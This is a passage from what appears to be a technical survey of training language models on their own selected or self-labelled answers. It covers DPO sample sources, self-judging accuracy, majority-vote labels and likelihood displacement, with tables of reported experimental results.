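Nobody has pairs from π*, so the experiment approximated them with the rejection sampling procedure described earlier. It compared three sources of data: the existing human preference dataset, whose answers came from a mixture of other models; pairs from the starting model; and pairs from the estimated target. A reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs from the last two sources. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by a larger language model, for models trained with DPO's loss function.

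| Trained model and task | Human pairs | Starting model's pairs | Estimated target's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters, summaries | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| 770 million parameters, dialogue | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| 11 billion parameters, summaries | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| 11 billion parameters, dialogue | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

Human raters who saw the small model's three outputs side by side also chose the one from training on the target pairs most often. For summaries, they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 21% for human pairs and 10% for the starting model's pairs. For dialogue, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, in the same order.

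The large jumps in dialogue come from replacing the human dataset, which changes the source of the answers, the labeller and the prompts all at once. Only the last two columns isolate the effect of the sampling distribution, and the gains there range from 0.3 to 3.5 points. The smallest of these may be noise, since the setting reported at 69.0% is listed at 68.5% in the paper's ablation.

Even these gains may not come from matching the target. Liu and colleagues chose answers from 64 scored candidates for the target version but from only eight for the starting-model version. The knockout tournament among all 64, which is not designed to match the target, reached 71.1%. They also sampled with β = 0.5 but used 0.05 for the corresponding constant in the loss. By the algebra behind DPO, that loss corresponds to the much sharper target for β = 0.05, so by their own argument the pairs came from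 the wrong distribution, yet the method still worked.

### Does maximum likelihood really need the target's pairs?

Strictly speaking, fitting DPO to preference pairs is maximum likelihood estimation whether the pairs come from the starting model, an unrelated model or any other source. Let q(y₁,y₂|x) be the probability that the source produces a given pair. The probability of observing the pair together with its label is q multiplied by the σ expression above. Taking logarithms makes q a separate term, and because that term doesn't contain the parameters of the model in training, it doesn't affect which parameters are best. Liu and colleagues themselves remark that the preference formula does not depend on where the pairs come from.

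With unlimited pairs, a source that gives every answer some chance, a fully flexible model and preferences that truly follow Bradley–Terry, all sources lead to the same π*. What changes with the source is how precisely a limited number of pairs pins down each part of it. Here is what 10,000 pairs would contain on average in the running example:

| Pair | From the weak model | From the target |
|---|---|---|
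| Good and good | 1 | 7,809 |
| Good and middling | 38 | 1,999 |
| Good and bad | 160 | 57 |
| Middling and middling | 361 | 128 |
| Middling and bad | 3,040 | 7 |
| Bad and bad | 6,400 | 0 |

Nearly two thirds of the weak model's pairs compare two bad answers. Only 199 contain a good answer, and only one could help distinguish between two good answers. Pairs from the target concentrate on the answers that the finished model is supposed to give, where errors in the estimate would do the most harm. But target pairs include fewer comparisons of good with bad answers than the weak model's pairs do, and almost none of middling with bad. If the model still has to learn those distinctions, sampling both answers from the target is a poor way to teach them.

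Later theoretical work has mostly favoured contrast between the two answers in a pair. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studied an idealised DPO with exact gradients, where all samplers reach the same optimum but at different speeds. With uniformly drawn pairs, the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. The faster scheme mixes uniform pairs with pairs that have one answer drawn from a distribution tilted towards high reward and the other from one tilted towards low reward. Close to the optimum, the error then roughly squares at each update, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001. A practical version beat ordinary DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset and 5.4% on a set of general prompts. *PILAF* (2025) also builds its pairs from two opposite variants of the current model, one optimistic and one conservative, and presents the scheme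 as optimal for both optimisation and statistics.

Real training does not meet the ideal conditions, so the source of the pairs can change the final model as well as how fast training reaches it. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't fit every comparison. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers in which DPO lowers the expected reward despite unlimited Bradley–Terry data. Changing only how often each pair appears can reverse the result. A model that can't fit every pair fits the frequent ones best, and for a weak starting model the frequent pairs compare bad answers.

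People's preferences may not follow Bradley–Terry either. For this reason, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call the independence from sampling fragile in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They mainly analyse IPO, a relative of DPO that scores each answer by its average chance of beating an answer from the sampling distribution. Even when preferences rank all the answers consistently, the choice of sampling distribution alone can in some cases put the best answer in any position except last. They also show that, under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling more from the top-ranked answers widens the gaps between answers in the trained model, which separates good answers from middling ones more sharply but somewhat reduces variety.

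Strong contrast between paired answers also helped in an experiment with a different model. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers per prompt from a supervised Llama-2-7B and kept every pair whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. The resulting model outscored one trained on the original annotated pairs in two standard tests of helpfulness. Pairing the best of the 16 answers with the worst also gave better results than the original pairs, with the same amount of data. Neither method tries to reproduce the target distribution π*, and the comparison did not include the method of Liu and colleagues, so the results support using the model's own answers and strong contrasts more than sampling from π*. The Olmo 3 recipe mentioned earlier goes even further towards contrast by pairing a large model's answers with a very small one's.

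The case for target pairs is thus weaker than Liu and colleagues suggested. The comparisons need to include good answers, and a weak model produces hardly any, but there is little reason to think that both answers in a pair should follow π*.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Selection also changes which prompts the model trains on. Suppose a developer draws the same number of answers to every prompt and keeps all the correct ones. A prompt's share of the training data is then proportional to

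ρ(x) · p(x)

where ρ(x) is how often the prompt occurs in the original set and p(x) is the chance that an answer to it passes. Two equally common prompts with pass rates of 1% and 30% end up with 3% and 97% of the data between them. The objective that training is supposed to maximise weights prompts by ρ(x) alone. Keeping exactly one answer per prompt restores the balance, but then the hard prompts contribute the middling and bad answers in the best-of-eight column above.

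Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used public dataset of mathematics solutions written by GPT-3.5. Competition problems of the highest difficulty level were the largest group in the original problem set. After sampling and filtering, 51.1% of them had no new solution, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions. Most of these problems were probably solvable, but giving every problem the same number of attempts allows too few for the hard ones. On a test sample of 500 competition problems, specialised models with seven billion parameters found a correct final answer to more than 99%, given enough attempts.

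The weaker the starting model, the more prompts drop out of the training data. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, ran the same loop with four models on mathematics problems, drawing eight samples per problem. Llama2-7B solved 52.6% of the problems at least once, Mistral-7B 61.9%, Llama3-8B 68.6% and DeepSeek-Math-7B 79.8%, so nearly half of the problems were missing from Llama2-7B's training data. Allowing up to 128 extra draws on the difficult problems raised the share Llama2-7B solved to 80.7%, but required seven times as many samples in total.

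Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for every problem that the model had failed, and results improved across models and sampling budgets. This suggests that losing hard prompts hurts performance, but the reference solutions also bring in outside knowledge. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, using models that read images as well as text. Their original problems were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. In the model-generated data, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent. The generated solutions were also shorter, averaging 277 tokens against 395 in the original data.

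Guo and colleagues then repeated the few correct solutions to hard problems until every solved problem appeared equally often. This added no new information, yet the average score on three tests rose from 41.0% to 42.8%. Some of the gain might come from the extra training steps that repetition adds, but capping each problem at four solutions, which shrinks the dataset, still gave 41.8%. So the mix of prompts itself seems to affect the score, by a point or two in this experiment.

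The most recent measurement, in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), used artificial counting problems and a base model with four billion parameters. Of 100 training prompts, 34 were hard, meaning the model solved them in at most one of eight attempts. Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. The hard prompts supplied 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or about 7%, and five of the 100 prompts supplied none. On 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0% and the models trained on filtered answers scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, so the heavy sampling produced no meaningful gain on these problems. Models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, scored between 40.7% and 58.0%.

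The missing hard prompts may not explain the whole difference, because GRPO also learns from failed answers and draws fresh samples at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry restricted the filtered training to the 73 prompts where some of the eight initial attempts succeeded and others failed. This did not help, contrary to the prediction registered in advance. However, the easier prompts among those 73 still supplied most of the kept answers. Chaudhry suggests capping the number of answers kept per prompt, but did not test this. Three rounds of fresh sampling recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap in overall accuracy, a gain about as large as the variation between machines. The study covers one task and one model, so it shows that filtering can fail on hard problems but does not establish why.

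Discarding failures also throws away partly correct work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on attempts to fix bugs in real software. Training on only the successful attempts improved the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%. When they also kept the failed attempts, but used a critic model to exclude the faulty steps from the loss, the improvement was 3.7%.

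Some developers drop the hard prompts on purpose. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which gives a recipe for training models that control robots and similar systems, sorts training examples by whether all, some or none of the sampled answers are correct. It keeps the mixed examples and a limited number of the easy ones. It excludes those with no correct answer from early training, on the grounds that they are far beyond the model's current ability and would contaminate the data with errors. This is reasonable if the developer brings the hard examples back once the model has improved. But a poorly aligned model may produce no correct answer in k attempts for most of the prompts that the training was for.

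Wrong samples can pass the filter whenever it is weaker than a check against the right answer. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a mathematics model with seven billion parameters nearly always failed about 18% of the problems in a large training set. On some of the problems it often got wrong, it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A majority vote would select these solutions, though a check against the right answer would remove them.

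## How a weak model mislabels its own answers

If nobody knows the right answer to check against, the model has to label its own answers. A poorly aligned model writes few good answers, and it may label those few as bad.

Suppose at first that the judge is fairly good, accepting 90% of good answers and 10% of the others. Of 10,000 answers from the weak model in the earlier examples, 100 are good. The judge accepts 90 of these and 990 of the rest, so only 8% of the accepted answers are good. Of 10,000 answers from the better model, 3,000 are good. The same judge accepts 2,700 of these and 700 of the rest, so 79% of the accepted answers are good.

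In both cases the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises them from 1:99 to 1:11 for the weak model. For 79% of the weak model's accepted answers to be good, the judge would have to accept only about 0.24% of the bad answers while still accepting 90% of the good ones. A loop with a judge of constant quality therefore gets its worst data in the early rounds, when the model has the most to learn.

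When the same network writes and judges the answers, its judgments are usually worse than this, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge. If a model has wrongly learned that a hot iron removes wine stains, it will recommend the iron in many of its answers and then give those answers full marks. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of other models' bad answers may accept far more of its own. If it accepted 30% of them, only 3% of the weak model's accepted answers would be good.

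### The generation-verification gap

Self-labelling can work at all because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something measurable, the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of a model's answers after its own judgements have filtered or reweighted them, minus their average quality before. If a share p of the answers is good, and the judge accepts a share a of the good ones and b of the others, the definition gives

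gap = p·(1 − p)·(a − b) / ( a·p + b·(1 − p) )

For the judge above, the gap is 7 percentage points with the weak model and 49 with the better one. If a equals b, the gap is zero and filtering only discards answers.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from several families, sampling 128 answers per prompt. The smallest models and Llama-2 7B solved a fair number of school and competition mathematics problems, but their gap on these problems was zero or negative under nearly every judging method. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, since another table gives Qwen-2 0.5B, one of these models, a gap of 3.4 points under one method. With the more stable methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute.

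They also had one model judge another's answers. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A weak generator would therefore benefit most from a strong judge, but it has only a weak one when it labels its own answers.

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished four-by-four sudoku mostly means looking for repeated digits, yet only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, gained anything from using their own judgement to filter their answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. For the 7B version, the gain was about zero.

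On trivia questions, none of the Qwen-2 models had a gap of even one point. Song and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a model that has never learned a fact cannot check it either. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They found that a model that has half learned a fact can tell a right answer from a wrong one before it can produce the right one, so a gap opened during training and usually closed later. An average over many trivia questions could easily miss this gap, because the model may know most of the facts either well or not at all.

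A half-learned fact is still of limited use to a self-labelling loop, because if the model almost never produces the right answer, the judge rarely has a correct answer to accept. Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on a new answer to an old question switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

### What each kind of label needs from the model

A model that grades its own answers has to follow the grading instructions, which a poorly aligned model may not do. A model that replies to a question about wine stains with more questions may do the same with the grading prompt. It also has to give different scores to better and worse answers. When Song and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Scoring like this produces many ties, and tied answers yield no preference pairs. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues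 had 70 billion parameters and started with examples of good grading.

In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) label a base model's answers without grading them. The model describes a helpful agent and a harmful one, then answers each question as both characters. They label each answer according to the character that gave it. Because a base model follows instructions poorly, some answers do not fit their character, so a filter removes pairs that are too similar. The remaining pairs carried a signal, since using them to adjust the model's internal activations, instead of training on them, improved more answers than it worsened in 87.5% of the combinations of model and task.

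The implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) is useful only if earlier training has already moved the model in the right direction. Before any training, π and π_ref are identical, so every answer scores zero. Chen and colleagues therefore start after a round of DPO on human preference data, and they warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the procedure collapse. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same human data.

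Other work finds the opposite ordering. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that implicit rewards consistently do worse than separately trained reward models of two to seven billion parameters across a range of datasets. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks for the cause in how the two kinds of model represent the reward. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if an implicit reward works best on text similar to what its own model writes, which is the text it scores in a self-labelling loop.

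The implicit reward also strongly favoured long answers, and those it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. One round of training on these labels raised a seven-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 12.7% to 13.3%. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character from the reward, the same procedure reached 18.9%. Prompting the model to grade its own answers gave 15.4%, so the implicit reward produced better labels only after they corrected a bias they already knew about.

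A majority vote is correct when the right answer is the most common one, even if it makes up less than 50% of the samples. If 30% of solutions are right and no wrong answer exceeds 5%, a large enough vote will nearly always be correct. If one particular mistake accounts for 40%, the vote will be wrong, and drawing more samples makes the wrong result more certain. When a solution is right 1% of the time, the right answer appears two or more times among eight samples on only 0.3% of problems, so any wrong answer that occurs twice will usually win.

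*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes training on majority votes as helpful when the initial majority is correct and harmful when it is wrong. However, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. This could happen if the rewarded solutions share some useful habit, such as finishing with a readable answer, but a developer could hardly rely on that improvement.

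### Small and large judges on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own labels with true labels in an otherwise identical loop. The main task was Knights and Knaves, a family of puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements.

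The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as correct if the share of favourable judgements reached a threshold, and as incorrect if the share of unfavourable ones did. The procedure discarded the rest and trained the model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In a second version, the model also wrote feedback on its answers and revised them, and each pair consisted of a rejected answer and its accepted revision. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

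| Model | Start | Own labels | Own labels with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

For the Gemma models, the column for own labels shows the best result from four thresholds. The 1B model's figure is unrepresentatively high, because the other three thresholds lowered its accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%.

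To see what went wrong, Qi and colleagues gave the judges 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The 1B model accepted 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy was 51%, and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, was 32%. The 4B model accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect answers, so its accuracy was 55% and its recall was 52%.

Qi and colleagues see low recall as an important bottleneck, since rejecting correct answers leaves few good examples to learn from. But recall alone is a poor measure of a judge, because one that accepts everything has a recall of 100%. The difference between the rates at which a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers matters more, and for the 1B model it is almost zero. If that model judges one correct and one incorrect answer independently and accepts only one, it picks the correct one 52% of the time. The same calculation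 gives 60% for the 4B model. With only 50 answers of each kind, neither figure is clearly better than guessing. After one round of training, however, the 4B judge accepted 31 correct and nine incorrect answers, which corresponds to 88%. The 1B judge improved much less, to about 67%.

Revision helps only if the model corrects more answers than it ruins. In a sample of 100 answers, one round of feedback led the 4B model to correct 27 wrong answers and ruin 12 right ones. For the 1B model, the two numbers were close. The 12B model did best, and Qi and colleagues point out that it reached 98.5% of the accuracy it got from true labels. However, it had most of that accuracy before training. Training on its own labels with revision raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, which is 87% of the 6.1 points it gained from true labels. The 1B model gained at most 0.6 points from its own labels, compared with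 4.7 from true labels.

Model size alone does not explain the results. Qwen2.5 7B gained less from its own labels than the smaller Gemma 3 4B, both in points and as a share of what true labels achieved. It also started with lower accuracy, which fits Qi and colleagues' estimate that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its labels do more good than harm. They acknowledge reports of self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and suggest that the outcome may depend heavily on the task and the model family. A small model that is a good starting point for school arithmetic may not be one for logic puzzles.

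The judge's apparent quality also depends on the task. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the 4B model's judgements agreed 81% to 89% of the time with those of a stronger model that had the answers, depending on the grading prompt. On puzzles, agreement was 53% to 60%. The base rate again explains part of this difference. The 4B model solves 76% of a similar set of mathematics problems, so a judge that accepted everything would be correct about three quarters of the time.

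### Checking the judge for consistency

A developer without true labels can still check whether the judge is consistent, and the check that takes the least compute is to repeat the question. If a judge is right 89% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three judgements should be right about 97% of the time. When Qi and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, with the grading prompt that had scored 89%, the majority was right 88% of the time. With three other prompts, voting gained at most about one point. The model mostly made the same mistakes each time, which a majority vote can't correct.

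Song and colleagues got better results by keeping only the answers that passed several kinds of judgement. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points when they used the model's probability for the word "Correct" and 2.8 points when they used a written assessment with a score. Requiring answers to pass both raised it to 7.7 points. The two methods' scores were only weakly correlated, so each caught some errors that the other missed.

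Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the judgements of successive versions of the model. They considered their Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, of about seven billion parameters, too small for prompted grading, and in their tests it did lower performance from the first round. They used implicit rewards instead. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not first train the model on human preference data, so the first labels favoured the answers that supervised training on 3,400 examples had made more likely.

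Without the consistency check, Llama-2's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 40.1% over two rounds of training on its own labels. When an outside reward model labelled its answers, with some help from the benchmarks' own training labels, accuracy rose to 59.4%. Llama-2 was therefore writing answers it could learn from but labelling them badly. The choice of labels mattered less for Llama-3, which rose from 80.2% to 80.7% with its own labels and to 82.1% with the outside labels.

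The check works as follows. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to every prompt. Let C be the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over the prompts. The training loss is then

C · L(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) · L(rejected, chosen)

where L is the DPO loss. If C is 0.73, the label counts with a weight of 73% and its reverse with a weight of 27%, so the model learns less from labels that it might change its mind about. In the ordinary loop with Llama-3, the first two versions agreed on only 39% of pairs, which is worse than tossing a coin. With the check, they agreed on 73%.

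With this loss, Llama-2 ended at 50.5% and Llama-3 at 83.4%. The check prevented the decline in Llama-2 but gave little of the improvement that better labels could have brought. A model that is consistently wrong passes the check, and even with it the judges ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly. When Wang, He and colleagues checked Llama-2's rankings against the outside reward model instead of its own earlier version, one round of training gave better results on four of the five benchmarks.

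### Wrong votes, and which labels to buy

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wrong majority votes. They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, drawing eight solutions per problem. One run rewarded solutions that matched the true answer, and a second rewarded those that matched the majority answer. A third did the same as the second but gave zero weight to problems where the majority was wrong.

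When the model trained on majority votes, performance improved at first and then fell sharply. The votes had been getting less accurate before the drop, a feedback effect that later rounds can strengthen. With the wrong votes masked, performance stayed stable. The wrong labels most likely caused the collapse. Masking also removes many of the harder problems, but the run with true labels included those problems and gave the best results.

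Masking requires the true answer to every problem, so it is useful only as a diagnosis. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore asked which problems a developer should label when the budget covers only 20% of them. They choose by how much the true label would change the update. Suppose five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, and the right answer is 15. Here GRPO also divides each solution's difference from the group average by the standard deviation. The two correct solutions score +1.73 with the true label but −1.29 with the majority vote, so training on the majority vote makes them less likely.

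The Corrective Advantage Gap is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of eight scores. Here it is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. In the simplest case, where the solutions pull the model's weights in unrelated directions with equal force, the cosine between the two updates is 1 − d²/(2G), where d is the distance and G is the number of solutions. Here the cosine is −0.75, so the vote pushes the model mostly the wrong way.

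If none of the eight solutions is correct, the true label gives all of them a score of zero and the distance is 2.8. Any problem with at least one outvoted correct solution scores above 4. The criterion therefore directs the budget to problems the model can already solve occasionally. When no solution is correct, obtaining the true answer prevents a harmful update but teaches the model nothing, and a very weak model has many such problems.

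Calculating this distance requires the label, so the method, called CARE, predicts it before buying one. Two small networks take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of final answers. The first network estimates whether the majority is right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimated reliability and weights them by that estimate. For the remaining problems, the second network estimates how many of the outvoted solutions are correct. CARE buys labels for the problems with the largest predicted distance and drops the rest. The purchased labels also train the two networks.

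| Model and task | Start | Majority votes | Random 20% true, votes for the rest | CARE, 20% true | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4B, mathematics | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8B, mathematics | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| 1.7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.8% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 21.0% | 20.9% |

Majority votes did improve the models in mathematics. Some of the gain probably came from better formatting, as the untrained 4B model scored no higher than the 1.7B one. The method also aims for the best checkpoint of each run, so these averages probably leave out much of the later decline.

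In mathematics, replacing a random fifth of the votes with true labels hardly helped. Training on that fifth alone gave better results, so the votes on the other problems were harmful. Even when Wang, Lu and colleagues used the actual distance to choose which problems got true labels, and kept the votes for the rest, the models did worse than with CARE. Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding doubtful votes.

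The researchers chose by hand what share of votes to trust for each model and task. In mathematics, they kept 25% for the two larger models and 10% for the 1.7B model. On the puzzles, where the 1.7B model started below 1%, they kept none.

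## What training on poor samples does to the model

The training step uses the selected answers unedited. Suppose the loop has kept an answer to the wine question that recommends cold water, then detergent, then a hot iron. The first two steps are sensible, but the iron sets the stain.

### Supervised training copies the whole answer

At each position in an answer, the network gives every possible next token v a raw score z_v, called a logit. The token's probability is exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), with the sum over all tokens u. Supervised training raises the log-likelihood of the kept answer,

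log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. The gradient with respect to the logit z_v at position t is

1[v = y_t] − π(v | x, y_<t)

where the first term is 1 for the token in the kept answer and 0 for every other token. If the model gave that token a probability of 20%, its logit gets a push of +0.8, and the other logits go down in proportion to their probabilities. The reward does not appear in this formula. The words about the iron get the same treatment as the words about cold water, and a stronger push if the model had considered them less likely.

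If the loop trained on all its samples, these pushes would cancel on average, because each answer would turn up exactly as often as the model already gives it. Any average change therefore comes from selection. If we treat each whole answer as a single choice, the average push on it is its share of the selected data minus its current probability. For the weak model's best-of-eight data, that is +0.07 for good answers, +0.56 for middling ones and −0.63 for bad ones. The model improves, but the upward push on middling answers is more than eight times that on good ones.

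The effect also spreads to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of many answers other than the training target. Answers similar to the target became more likely at first and less likely later. The target answers to other training questions became more likely throughout, even as responses to questions they did not fit. Similarly, if a list of laundry questions is kept as a training answer to the wine prompt, the model could become more likely to give that list in response to a prompt about coffee.

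Even so, *Learning from Mistakes* (Xueyun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised training on reasoning with wrong final answers can help on tasks unlike the training data, since many intermediate steps are valid.

### A preference pair with two bad answers

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = −β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward, β·log(π_θ/π_ref). A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer y_w up and the rejected answer y_l down. The factor σ(…) is one half at the start and shrinks as the model separates the two. No part of the expression measures whether either answer is any good.

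Suppose the 90% that the model gives to lists of laundry questions consists of a short list (40%) and a long one (50%), and the judge prefers the short one. With β = 0.1, here are three possible results of training on this pair:

| Answer | Start | Separate scores | Vague reply gains | Useful reply gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list (chosen) | 40% | 83% | 20% | 20% |
| Long list (rejected) | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
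| Vague reply | 9% | 6% | 76.5% | 9% |
| Useful reply | 1% | 0.7% | 1% | 68.5% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

The loss is the same in all three cases because the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has risen tenfold. In the last two, the chosen answer's own probability has halved.

The "separate scores" column shows what would happen if the model could adjust each answer's score independently. DPO would raise the score of the short list, lower that of the long list by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. The model would then give a bad answer 93% of the time instead of 90%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that DPO does not change the likelihood of a good answer that appears in none of the pairs. In this idealised case, such an answer keeps its score, but its probability falls from 1%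 to 0.7% because the probabilities must add up to one.

A real network stores all its answers in the same weights, so training that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. The outcome depends on how the network represents the answers.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the DPO loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

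Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. After some supervised training, they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The probability of the preferred token fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting they tried, across three models.

This happens because the model computes the logit of a token v as the inner product of a vector h, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector W_v. Training on the pair moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, which changes each token's logit in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference. In an invented example with two dimensions, let "No" be (−2, −1), "Never" (−2.5, 1) and "Yes" (2, −1). The difference is (0.5, −2), in which the negative meaning that "No" and "Never"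 share has largely cancelled out. Its inner product with "No" is 1 and with "Yes" is 3, so the logit of "Yes" rises three times as fast.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability in the subsets with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the effect.

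In the most worrying result, training a model to prefer refusals among its own answers made it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer unsafe prompts twice and trained it on the pairs. In over 70% of them, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after training on the full dataset. It also fell after training only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals, but rose after training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

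These pairs were on-policy, so fresh sampling does not prevent displacement. A weak model is especially at risk because most of its random pairs compare two bad answers. But Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general helpfulness, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The risk seems greater where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where several earlier papers found that DPO lowered performance.

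Later work has refined the explanation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the lost likelihood to a few outlier tokens rather than to the whole answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that the penalty for leaving the reference model must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but not that meeting it is enough. The theory covers only the optimum, not the training that leads to it.

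### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe another way for the chosen answer to lose probability, which depends mainly on how unlikely the rejected answer already is. Lowering the log-probability of a token y_l pushes the logit of every token v by

π(v) − 1[v = y_l]

This is the supervised formula with its sign reversed. It pushes up every token except y_l in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these gains the most. The table shows one large step applied to an unlikely token and, separately, to the most likely one.

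| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering the probability of token D, which the model rarely produced, also takes probability from B and C and gives it all to A. Lowering the probability of A raises that of every other token. The squeezing of probability into A is worse when the rejected token is less likely and when the model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

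In a DPO pair, the upward push on the chosen answer offsets this effect as long as the two answers share the same beginning. After the first token that differs, the contexts differ too, and nothing directly offsets the downward push on the rejected answer's remaining tokens.

Ren and Sutherland measured the effect on answers that other models had written. During eight passes of DPO, nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. They also tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer to find out where the probability went. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

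In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) confirmed the effect on four models and linked it more directly to rejected answers that are already unlikely. With standard DPO on Pythia-410M, the log-likelihood of chosen answers fell by 11.9, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. When they weakened the downward push only on rejected answers that already had a low probability, the log-likelihood of chosen answers rose by about 1.2.

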